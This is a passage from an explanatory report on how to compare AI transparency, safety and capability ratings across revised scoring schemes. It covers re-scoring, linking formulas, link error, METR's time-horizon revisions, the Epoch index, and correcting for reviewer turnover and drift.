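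The other 55 questions are the problem. A company that wrote nothing about synthetic data in 2024 may have had nothing to disclose, or may have left it out because nobody asked. If reviewers mark every omission as a failure, nearly every company will seem to have improved. If they give a range of possible scores, it could be up to 55 points wide. A score out of 45 would cover less but be far more useful. Applying the 2024 rules to the 2025 reports would raise the same problem for the questions Stanford CRFM dropped.

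Missing answers can be a problem even among the 45. A company that described its model's capabilities in general terms in 2024 had no reason to say which ones it had optimised. Reviewers would need a separate label for answers the old question did not require.

Anyone re-scoring the 2024 reports would also have to allow for companies' responses to their initial scores. In 2025, Stanford CRFM sent each company its initial scores. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points as a result. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Companies had a similar chance to respond in 2024, but they were answering the old questions. Without another round of responses, the new 2024 scores could be too low by more than the 6-point change among matched companies.

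Comparisons with 2023 also depend on how the evidence was gathered. The average for the six companies rated in all three editions was 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Anthropic's rise from 36 in 2023 to 46 in 2025 looks like the fairest of these comparisons, since Stanford CRFM's researchers gathered the evidence both times. But in 2025 they also used an AI agent to search. For the six companies that submitted no report, the agent found relevant material the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed material they had found on an average of 8. Researchers working without the agent in 2023 probably missed a good deal too, so a more thorough search may explain some of Anthropic's gain.

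In late July 2026, Stanford CRFM still presented the December 2025 edition as its latest. If the next edition keeps the 2025 indicators, the two can be compared directly without re-scoring. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to improve, because EU law requires developers to publish a summary of that data and the 2025 indicators follow the categories in the official template. Such a rise would reflect a real increase in disclosure, though the law would have caused much of it.

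### Comparing countries without comparing scores

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) changed so much between its 2024 and 2026 editions that Adeleke and colleagues do not compare countries' overall scores. The first edition had 19 thematic areas in three dimensions, and the second has 38 indicators in five. Background conditions were coefficients that adjusted a country's other scores in 2024, but they are a separate component in 2026. A country's score could therefore change even if it adopted no new laws or programmes.

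Adeleke and colleagues match 14 of the 2026 indicators to 13 from 2024. For these, they compare only facts that both editions recorded: whether a country has a policy framework on the subject, what type it is, whether it is enforceable, and whether the government or a civil society organisation has at least one relevant initiative.

Recording only whether there is at least one initiative helps avoid a false increase. In 2024, researchers could record one government action for each subject, while the new rules allow up to three initiatives for each framework, so a count could rise even if governments did nothing new. A yes-or-no score is much safer, but it could still rise because researchers who look for three initiatives may be more likely to find one.

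Adeleke and colleagues also re-scored old evidence where definitions had changed. The 2024 edition had one indicator on labour protection and the right to work, which the 2026 edition splits into labour protections and retraining. The team assigned each item of 2024 evidence to one or both of the new indicators. This one-way re-scoring works here because the old evidence already covered both subjects. If the team had only relabelled the old indicator, a country with a retraining programme could have received credit for protecting workers' rights.

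Other matches are looser. Adeleke and colleagues pair the 2026 indicator on whether governments include civil society in AI policymaking with a 2024 indicator on national AI policy, because they examine the national policy document for both. A comparison can show whether a country had such a policy at each edition, but not whether civil society gained more influence over it.

GIRAI counted a draft policy as a government action in 2024, but an active draft can count as a framework in 2026. Unless an analyst also reclassifies the 2024 drafts under the 2026 rule, a country that only kept the same draft under discussion could appear to have gained a framework. The 2024 edition covered work by universities and companies as well as civil society organisations, so a fair comparison has to remove the university and company initiatives from the older data.

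The matched set leaves out four policy subjects in the 2026 index: environmental impact, AI literacy, AI-facilitated misinformation and violence, and public disclosure of the algorithms governments use. The comparison therefore can't show progress on these subjects. GIRAI's choice of countries depends partly on where it can find suitable researchers, so averages should include only countries that both editions covered.

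Financial Nigeria reported that responsible AI content in the Global South's policy frameworks had risen to 88 per cent since the first edition, but that 78 per cent of these frameworks were non-binding. The rise suggests that governments are writing more about responsible AI, but we can't tell how much more without the starting percentage. A framework can also cover responsible AI without anyone acting on it.

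GIRAI's 2026 edition also found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases worldwide and 45 per cent in the Global South. It measures implementation in more detail than the 2024 edition, so these figures can't be compared with a similar percentage from that year. The press statement in the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* nevertheless quotes GIRAI's founder, Rachel Adams, on a "persistent gap" between commitment and capability. The matched evidence could show where a framework still had no government initiative in 2026, which would support part of that claim, but it could not show whether existing initiatives had become more effective.

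Financial Nigeria also wrote that the average GIRAI score "remains low at 35 out of 100". The word "remains" implies a comparison with the 2024 average, which Adeleke and colleagues avoid making.

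## Linking two scales when they share only some companies or tests

When too little old evidence survives for re-scoring, an analyst can still estimate a conversion between the two scales from the companies, AI models or test items that appear on both. Statisticians call this linking. The shared companies, models or items serve as anchors, and their quality limits how good the conversion can be.

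### What the schemes need to share

The most direct method is for the rater to apply both schemes to the same companies at the same date. The companies can't have changed between the two scores, so any difference comes from the change of scheme and from noise. FLI rated eight companies in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, but seven months apart. The differences between those scores include the effects of whatever the companies did in the meantime, so they can't be used to convert scores from one scheme to the other.

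If two editions cover different companies, shared indicators can link them. In an invented example, the companies in the old edition average 60 per cent overall and 60 per cent on ten indicators that the new edition keeps. The new edition covers a different group, which averages 45 per cent overall and 50 per cent on the same ten indicators. The new group is therefore 10 points weaker on the shared indicators. If it is also 10 points weaker on everything else, it would have averaged 50 per cent under the old scheme, so the new scheme lowers scores by 5 points.

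Linking two scales through shared indicators only works if those indicators resemble the full set in subject and difficulty. In Stanford CRFM's transparency index, nine indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, which is too few to represent the other 91.

Raters who test AI models directly can link two scales more easily than raters who assess company conduct, because they can run last year's model on this year's test for as long as the developer still offers it. Nobody can go back and observe how a company treated whistleblowers last year.

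### Three conversions

In an invented example, a company scores 58 under the old scheme and 44 under the new one in the overlap year, then 40 under the new scheme a year later. A reader comparing the published scores sees a fall from 58 to 40. An analyst can put the 40 on the old scale using one of three formulas, where x is the later score and O and N are the old-scheme and new-scheme scores in the overlap year.

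| Method | Score on the old scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference splice | x + (O − N) | 40 + 14 = 54 |
| Ratio splice | x × O/N | 40 × 58/44 = 52.7 |
| Linear link | mean of O + (SD of O / SD of N) × (x − mean of N) | 58 + (15/12) × (40 − 44) = 53 |

The linear link uses the means and standard deviations (SDs) of all companies' scores in the overlap year. In this example, the company's own scores happen to equal the means, and the SDs are 15 on the old scale and 12 on the new one.

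All three methods convert a 44 on the new scale to a 58 on the old one. Each additional point on the new scale adds 1 point on the old scale under the difference splice, 1.32 under the ratio splice and 1.25 under the linear link, so the results diverge more as the company's score moves further from its score in the overlap year.

A difference splice is justified if the new scheme moves every score by the same number of points. This would happen if a rater with 100 indicators replaced 14 that every company met with 14 that none of them meets. A ratio splice is justified if the new scheme changes every score by the same percentage. It also needs a meaningful zero, as when a company that discloses nothing gets no points under either scheme. A linear link is more flexible because it allows for a new scheme that both shifts scores and stretches or compresses the differences between companies,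 but it takes several companies to estimate.

All of these formulas can produce scores outside the limits of a scale. A new score of 90 would become 104 out of 100 with the difference splice and 119 with the ratio splice. An analyst should therefore avoid converting scores far from those in the overlap year.

Often no conversion is necessary. The new scale alone shows that the company lost 4 points after the overlap year. A link is useful for comparisons with earlier years. If the company had scored 50 two years before the overlap, the difference splice would show a gain of 4 points by the latest edition, while the ratio splice would show a gain of only 2.7.

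### When a conversion is fair

Educational testers have worked out the most detailed rules for linking, because a student's result shouldn't depend on which version of an exam she took. Paul Holland and Neil Dorans set out requirements in *Linking and Equating* (2006), and Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan cover them in the textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*. The strictest kind of link, called equating, makes scores from two tests interchangeable.

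Linking two scales requires both tests to measure the same thing. FLI's Current Harms domain doesn't meet this condition, because FLI added incidents and military use to it in 2026. A formula could convert the scores, but a converted 2.0 would not mean the same thing as a 2.0 from before the change.

The two tests also need similar reliability. Suppose companies' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on both scales, and noise has a standard deviation of 3 on the old scale and 8 on the new one. The observed standard deviations are then 10.4 and 12.8. A linear link matches them by multiplying changes in the new scores by 0.82, even though the extra spread comes only from noise, so a real gain of 10 points shrinks to about 8.

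Symmetry means that converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score. The three formulas above are symmetric, but regression, the usual tool for prediction, is not. Suppose the mean is 58 on the old scale and 44 on the new one, both standard deviations are 10, and the correlation between the scales is 0.8. Regression predicts an old-scale score of 50 for a company with 34 on the new scale. A second regression in the opposite direction converts that 50 to 37.6 instead of 34. Regression pulls each prediction towards the mean. This makes sense for a best guess about one company, but after a change of scheme it would make every weak company look better and every strong one look worse.

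The same conversion should also work for every subgroup. In another invented example, a new scheme lowers the scores of companies that release their model weights by 20 points and those of other companies by 8. If the two groups are equally large, the average drop is 14 points, and adding 14 to every new score underrates the first group and overrates the second by 6 points each. Before using one formula for all companies, the analyst should estimate separate formulas for open and closed developers, or for American and Chinese ones, and compare them.

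Few revisions of a safety rating will meet all these conditions. A weaker link can still be useful if the rater calls it an approximate correspondence. American universities use tables of approximate correspondences to compare applicants who took the SAT with those who took the ACT, although the two exams are not interchangeable.

### Link error

Even a well-designed conversion is an estimate, and a different set of anchors would have produced a slightly different one. Link error measures this uncertainty. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, includes it whenever it compares results from different years:

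standard error of a change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link error²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages. In its earlier rounds, PISA estimated the link error from the questions it used in both years. If some of these questions became easier or harder relative to the others, the link depended on which questions were shared. PISA therefore divided the standard deviation of these shifts in difficulty by the square root of the number of shared questions.

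In an invented example, a country's average falls from 500 to 493 and each average has a standard error of 2.5. Without a link error, the standard error of the change is 3.5 and the fall is barely statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. A link error of 3 raises the standard error to 4.6, and the fall is no longer significant.

Testing more pupils reduces the first two terms but not the link error. Averaging over many countries doesn't reduce it either, because the same conversion applies to all of them. If the conversion is 3 points too low, every country's change in score comes out 3 points too low. The error cancels out when PISA compares two countries' progress over the same years, just as a panel that is equally stricter with every company leaves their ranking unchanged.

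### Seven companies

AI safety ratings cover far fewer companies than PISA has pupils or questions. Suppose a rater scores seven companies under both schemes, and their scores are 4, 8, 10, 14, 15, 20 and 27 points lower under the new one. The average gap is 14 points and its standard deviation is 7.7, so the link error is 7.7/√7, or 2.9. With so few companies, a 95 per cent range extends 2.45 standard errors either side of the average gap, which is 7 points. An industry average of 40 on the new scale would become 54 on the old, with a range from 47 to 61. If the industry had averaged 50 on the old scale before the overlap, the rater could not tell whether it had improved.

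A converted score is less certain for a company that joins after the overlap. Its gap could fall inside or outside the range of the other companies' gaps, so its converted score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. For a company that took part in the overlap, the rater can use that company's own gap, but this gap includes the noise in two single scores.

With 14 companies and the same spread, the range for the average narrows to 4.5 points on either side. Narrowing it to 1 point would take about 230 companies, so the rater would do better to find out why the gaps differ. If the seven companies' gaps depend mostly on one new indicator, reporting that indicator separately may remove much of the spread.

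Seven companies are also too few for the most flexible kind of link, which matches whole distributions. Testing organisations with thousands of candidates can match the score at each percentile of one test to the score at the same percentile of the other. With seven companies, each one accounts for about 14 percentiles. The resulting curve would fit the noise in each company's score and could not convert scores above the highest or below the lowest. Even a linear link is hard to estimate reliably here, since a standard deviation calculated from seven companies could easily be a third too high or half the true value.

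### METR's new time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems' capabilities, revised its best-known scale in January 2026 and ran many older models on the new version, so its results show how linking works with real numbers. The scale measures capability rather than safety, but it affects judgements about dangerous autonomy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of such risks.

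METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Human working time gives very different tests a common unit. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from those that take a person one second to research problems designed to take a full working day.

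For Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks, updated 53 and added 73. This raised the total from 170 to 228, of which 102 were unchanged. METR also switched the software that runs the tests. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some models because their developers had withdrawn them and others because they had never been near the frontier. The announcement gives the old and new estimates for seven leading models.

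| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

These models did not change, so the differences in their results come from the scheme change and noise. A month before the revision, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the highest value yet. After the revision, the same model's horizon was 5 hours and 20 minutes.

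METR also ran some models on the old tasks with the new software, which helps separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks. Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes with the new software, then rose to 320 with the new tasks. o3's fell from 94 to 78, then rose to 121. The new tasks therefore had a larger effect than the new software. But on the new tasks, o3 did slightly better with the new software (119 minutes) than with the old (116), so the software didn't consistently raise or lower results.

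A linear link on the logarithms of the horizons fits these models better than any single ratio splice, because the ratio varies from model to model. A splice based on GPT-5 would multiply old horizons by 1.55, while one based on the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would multiply them by 0.42. For the seven models in the table, the linear link has a slope of 1.27, so each doubling on the old scale corresponds to 1.27 doublings on the new one.

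This stretching also explains the change in METR's estimated trend. The horizon of the leading models had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old scale and every 131 days on the new one, or 1.26 times as fast. Since 2024, it had doubled every 109 days on the old scale and every 89 days on the new one. METR notes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

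The linear link could also convert the horizons of models that METR did not re-run. Grok 4's old horizon of 109 minutes would become about 130 minutes. But the seven models scatter widely around the line, so the 95 per cent range for one converted model is from about half to twice the estimate, without counting the uncertainty in Grok 4's original horizon.

For the longest trend, which starts in 2019, METR used the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new values for later models, without converting either. The doubling time for this combined series was 196 days, the same as before. This is only weak evidence that the trend is robust, because the earliest points are the same in both series. Keeping the old values may still be sensible, because the added tasks all came from a set of longer ones and would probably have made little difference to models that could only do tasks that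 take humans a few seconds. A conversion based on GPT-4 would have cut these early models' horizons by about half.

### The correction of March 2026

About a month later, METR changed the values again, this time to fix a mistake. As METR (2026) explains, it estimates each horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The original calculation also included a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models pass most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50 per cent only near or beyond the longest tasks, and flattening these curves moves that point to even longer tasks. Removing the penalty on 3 March lowered recent models' 50 per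 cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier models.

METR's account of the correction doesn't give a new doubling time, but a rough calculation suggests it would lengthen by about 5 per cent, from 131 to 138 days. The horizon doubled 6.5 times between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and taking 20 per cent off the end point removes 0.3 doublings. The change of tasks in January therefore affected the trend much more than the mistake did.

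A correction of this kind doesn't create a break in series if the rater recalculates every earlier value, as METR did. But comparisons that mix values from before and after the correction are misleading. For example, comparing Opus 4.5's uncorrected 320 minutes with the corrected 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, would make the gain look too small.

The 12-hour figure is uncertain. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few to show where it would fail. When METR left out the public tasks, the estimated horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

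As an experiment, METR also counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50 per cent at a shorter task length. METR found that giving all models the same steepness predicted unseen results better than estimating it separately for each one. Models near the top of a scale make poor anchors, because their scores depend heavily on the choice of curve.

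In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and in May it added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published another update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also had models do work that requires judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Anyone comparing horizons from this update with those from Time Horizon 1.1 should first check which models METR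 measured on both sets of tasks.

Newsroom America also wrote that METR's original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months. The doubling time in the original trend, from March 2025, was about seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023, so readers might wrongly conclude that the pace had stayed the same since the first plot.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

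METR puts tasks on one scale by how long they take humans, which works only if human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As models crossed this range after 2023, their horizons could double several times with relatively little improvement in ability.

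The alternative is to estimate difficulty from the AI systems' own results. Item response theory, which PISA also uses, estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. Anson Ho and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They model a system's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

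where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

This makes it possible to compare systems that never took the same test. In an invented example with α set to 1, system A scores 27 per cent on benchmark 1 and system B scores 73 per cent. On the harder benchmark 2, B scores 27 per cent and system C scores 73 per cent. If benchmark 1 has a difficulty of 0, A's capability is −1 and B's is 1. B's score on benchmark 2 then implies a difficulty of 2, so C's capability is 3. The model predicts that C would score 95 per cent on benchmark 1.

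The chain also explains why old scores change when someone estimates the model again. Suppose a better run raises B's score on benchmark 2 from 27 to 50 per cent. Benchmark 2 must then be easier than it seemed, with a difficulty of 1, so C's estimated capability falls from 3 to 2 even though its own result is still 73 per cent. With real data, each system has many connections to others, so one new result usually moves old scores much less.

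Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change its result. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other score can change when Epoch adds systems or benchmarks. Readers should compare scores only from the same release of the index, and should not treat a small revision to an old model's score as new information about that model.

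New systems can also change the estimated trend. Anthropic has its own version of the index, and in November 2026 METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in an earlier document. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR also cautioned that the index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

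Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics but did not see the same pattern on a fourth, WeirdML V2. Using a single capability score means assuming that systems improve in roughly the same way across all the benchmarks. If they don't, the trend depends on which benchmarks the score includes.

A link between two capability scales can also fail outside the data used to estimate it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a rule of thumb that equates five ECI points with a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success. By this rule, leading models should manage tasks 33 times as long as those they reliably complete inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Part of the gap comes from different units, since specialists may finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people who provided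 its human times. But even after a full tenfold correction, the predicted horizons would be three or four times too long, and Naam's figure for OpenAI already includes a generous adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The rule was estimated from benchmark results, and real research work is messier than benchmark tasks.

### Could safety benchmarks share a scale?

The ECI and METR's time horizons measure capability, and a higher score can mean greater danger if a model's safeguards don't improve as well. No published scale appears to link safety benchmarks in the same way, although the formula would work with any set of scores.

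The main obstacle is that safety may not be a single quality. A model can refuse every dangerous question about viruses and still lie under pressure. In FLI's winter 2025 edition, GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on three benchmark sets and lost on the fourth. One reversal could be noise, but if such reversals are common, a single score will predict results badly. An analyst can test this by hiding some known results and checking how well a single score for each model predicts them.

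A joint scale might also measure general capability rather than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capabilities. Any safety scale should therefore exclude benchmarks on which models improve simply by becoming more capable, or at least report them separately.

Linking two versions of one safety test is more realistic. MLCommons could run the same models on the old and new prompts and publish both unsafe-response rates, much as METR did with its tasks. The models should range from very safe to very unsafe, so that the link doesn't depend on extrapolation.

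## Keeping reviewers and automated graders to one standard

Linking two scales works only if graders apply each scheme consistently. Even when the written rules stay the same, scores can shift because reviewers join, leave or become stricter. Replacing an AI model used as a grader can have the same effect.

### A lower score without a lower opinion

In this invented example, three reviewers grade a company in each edition. After the first edition, Dev, who is strict, replaces Ana, who is lenient, but the company does nothing differently.

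| Reviewer | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | B+ (3.3) | Left the panel |
| Ben | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Chloe | C (2.0) | C (2.0) |
| Dev | Not yet on the panel | D+ (1.3) |
| Average | 2.53 (C+) | 1.87 (C-) |

The score falls by 0.67 points, although nobody thinks less of the company than before. Dev would have given it a D+ the first time too. Ben and Chloe graded it in both editions, and their grades averaged 2.15 each time, so comparing only the returning reviewers' grades correctly shows no change.

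The Future of Life Institute's panel has changed in every edition. Six reviewers graded the summer 2025 edition, and Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined them for the winter edition. By summer 2026, two of those eight, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, had left and Robert Trager had joined, which made seven. The institute nonetheless describes the 2026 panel as largely unchanged.

Suppose that every reviewer grades every domain, that the two who left were half a point more lenient than the six who stayed, and that the newcomer is half a point stricter than those six. Losing the two lenient reviewers lowers the average by 0.5 × 2/8, or 0.125 points, and adding the strict one lowers it by 0.5 × 1/7, or 0.07, so every company would lose about 0.2 points. The eight companies in both editions lost 0.16 points on average, so the change of panel could explain the whole decline. If the departed reviewers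 were strict and the newcomer lenient by the same amounts, the change would instead raise scores by about 0.2 points and could hide a real decline of that size.

A uniform shift can't explain why Meta gained 0.22 points while DeepSeek lost 0.55, but a change of reviewers might, because reviewers may differ more about some companies than others. In the 2026 Governance domain, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation. If reviewers who give credit for a clean record leave the panel, companies that disclose little lose the most.

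FLI could check this with the grades it already has. For the six reviewers who served on both of the latest panels, it could average the changes in their grades, using only the companies and domains that each reviewer graded both times. For the change from summer 2025 to summer 2026, it could use the four reviewers who served throughout: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. Outsiders can't do this without the individual grades, but FLI could publish the average change among returning reviewers without revealing those grades.

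### When the same reviewers expect more

Comparing only returning reviewers' grades removes the effect of turnover but not of reviewer drift, a change over time in how strictly reviewers grade the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lets reviewers choose their own weights, so a reviewer who gave the most weight to external testing in one edition may give the most to internal monitoring in the next. FLI acknowledged in summer 2025 that this flexibility "may introduce inconsistencies".

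Reviewers may also expect more as AI systems become more capable. FLI asks them to use absolute standards, but they still have to decide what counts as adequate. Under the rubric for safety frameworks by Alaga and colleagues, an A explicitly requires effort "clearly commensurate with the stakes", and a C means that the effort falls just short. An unchanged framework could therefore drop from an A to a C because the company's models had become more dangerous.

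That drop would be informative, since the same precautions protect people less well against a more dangerous system. But it would be wrong to report that the company had weakened its framework. A rater can avoid this mistake by asking reviewers for two grades, one for how well the company's practices meet a fixed description and one for whether those practices are enough for its current systems.

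### Re-grading old files and grading invented ones

The most direct test for drift is to have the current panel grade old evidence again. FLI could start with Risk Assessment, where most grades fell in 2026 although the indicators stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute published the winter 2025 evidence for this domain in about 13 pages, so the extra reading would be manageable. The test would work as follows:

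1. Staff divide the old and new evidence into one file per company and edition.
2. They put all the files in the same format and remove dates, edition names and, where possible, the names of companies and models.
3. They shuffle the files and give them to the reviewers without saying which are old.
4. They compare the current panel's grades for the old files with its grades for the new ones.
5. They also compare each returning reviewer's new grade for an old file with the grade that the same person gave it originally.

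Step 4 estimates how much the companies changed, because the same people grade both sets of files at the same time. Step 5 estimates drift. Suppose a company's published grade falls by 0.4 points, but the current panel grades its old file only 0.1 points higher than its new one. The other 0.3 points come from turnover, drift and noise.

Eight old files are enough for a useful estimate of the panel's drift but not of each reviewer's. If a reviewer's two grades for an unchanged file differ randomly with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard error of the estimated drift is 0.4/√8, or 0.14 points, for one reviewer and 0.4/√56, or 0.05 points, for seven reviewers together.

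Reviewers may still recognise some of the real companies. Fixed hypothetical cases, also called anchoring vignettes, avoid this problem. A rater might describe an imaginary company that tests for biological risks before release, pays for its own outside evaluations and has no whistleblowing policy. Reviewers grade the same description in every edition, and if the average falls from 2.3 to 2.0, they have become about 0.3 points stricter. The rater needs several cases, from very weak to very strong companies, because reviewers may become stricter about good companies but not bad ones. It should also rotate some of the cases so that reviewers don't repeat the grades they remember.

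A rater can prepare for turnover by having reviewers overlap. Before Ana leaves, she and her replacement, Dev, grade the same files, and the average gap between their grades shows how much the change of reviewer will move the score. If the gap varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error of the average is 0.2 points for nine companies in one domain and 0.08 for nine companies in six domains.

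Discussion among reviewers can also bring their standards closer. Alaga and colleagues suggest a Delphi study, in which reviewers grade independently, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades. This may reduce disagreement within one edition, but one persuasive reviewer can change the whole panel's grades, and reviewers may settle on a different standard at next year's workshop. The rater should therefore also keep the grades from before the discussion.

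### Estimating each reviewer's severity

When different reviewers grade different companies or domains, a simple average confuses strict reviewers with weak companies. Many-facet Rasch measurement, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s, estimates both at once. It is common in exams where several examiners mark essays or speaking tests. Its basic equation is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

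Pₖ is the probability that the reviewer gives grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the grade just below it. B is how good the company is, D is how hard it is to do well in the domain, C is how severe the reviewer is, and Fₖ is how hard it is to get from the lower grade to the higher one. A higher B makes the higher grade more likely, while higher values of D, C or Fₖ make it less likely.

Suppose that B − D − Fₖ is 0.5 for a company on the border between a D and a C. For a lenient reviewer with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so a C is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as a D. For a strict reviewer with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds are 0, so the two grades are equally likely. A computer finds the values that best fit all the grades, and the rater can then estimate the grade each company would have received from a reviewer of average severity.

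This works only if overlapping assignments connect the reviewers' grades. If Ana grades only American companies, Dev grades only Chinese ones, and Dev's grades are lower, nobody can tell whether he is stricter or his companies are worse. A third reviewer who grades some companies from both groups makes their grades comparable. FLI's panel could supply at most 7 × 9 × 6 = 378 grades in 2026, which is probably enough to estimate each reviewer's general severity, but not their severity towards each company.

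The equation also assumes that a strict reviewer is equally strict with every company, which may not be true with free weighting. A reviewer who cares a lot about military use may grade Anthropic harshly and Z.ai normally, and a single severity value would then correct both grades wrongly. Analysts can look for such patterns in the gaps between actual and predicted grades.

Even a good severity model can't detect a drift that all reviewers share. If every returning reviewer becomes stricter by the same amount, the grades look the same as they would if every company had become worse. To tell the two apart, the rater needs either something that has not changed, such as an old file or a hypothetical case, or an independent measure of how the companies have changed.

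### Bridges and vignettes in democracy ratings

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, faces the same problem on a much larger scale. It asks thousands of experts to rate countries on matters such as press freedom and judicial independence, usually at least five for each question and country. Most know only one country well, so an expert on Norway and an expert on Brazil may use the same rating scale differently.

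V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country over many years, which it calls bridge coding, or several other countries for a single year. If the Norwegian and Brazilian experts each give their own country a 3, but someone who rates both gives Norway a 3 and Brazil a 2, that suggests the Brazilian expert is more generous. V-Dem also asks experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, so that even experts who have rated no real country in common can be compared. Its statistical model then estimates where each expert places the boundaries between ratings and how reliable each expert is.

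Kyle Marquardt and Daniel Pemstein tested models of this kind in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (2018), using V-Dem's ratings and simulated data for which they knew the right answers. The models beat simple averages when experts differed in reliability and in how they used the scale, and generally performed well when experts did not differ. In later simulations, reported in *Estimating Latent Traits from Expert Surveys* (2023), they found that averages did about as well when these differences were small. FLI would therefore need to know how much its reviewers differ before it could tell whether a model was worth the extra work.

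Adjusting ratings with vignettes can reverse a conclusion. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after the researchers adjusted for how each person had rated the same imaginary people.

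The adjustment assumes that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way and that people apply the same standard to vignettes as to real cases. Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions in *Slipping Anchor?*, using older English people's reports of their memory and mobility. They rejected both, although a weaker test did not reject the second for memory and other mental abilities. The participants were rating themselves, so the study doesn't show that vignettes fail with expert reviewers. Still, it is a reason to check vignettes against re-graded real files before using them to adjust scores.

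Researchers still disagree about whether V-Dem's experts have all drifted in the same direction. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) looked at more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of the global decline that expert ratings show. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues (2024), many of whom work on V-Dem, replied that such indicators miss important parts of democracy. For example, a government can still hold elections but win them unfairly. Bridge coding can't settle the disagreement because it compares experts only with one another.

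### Did firms get weaker or did credit agencies get stricter?

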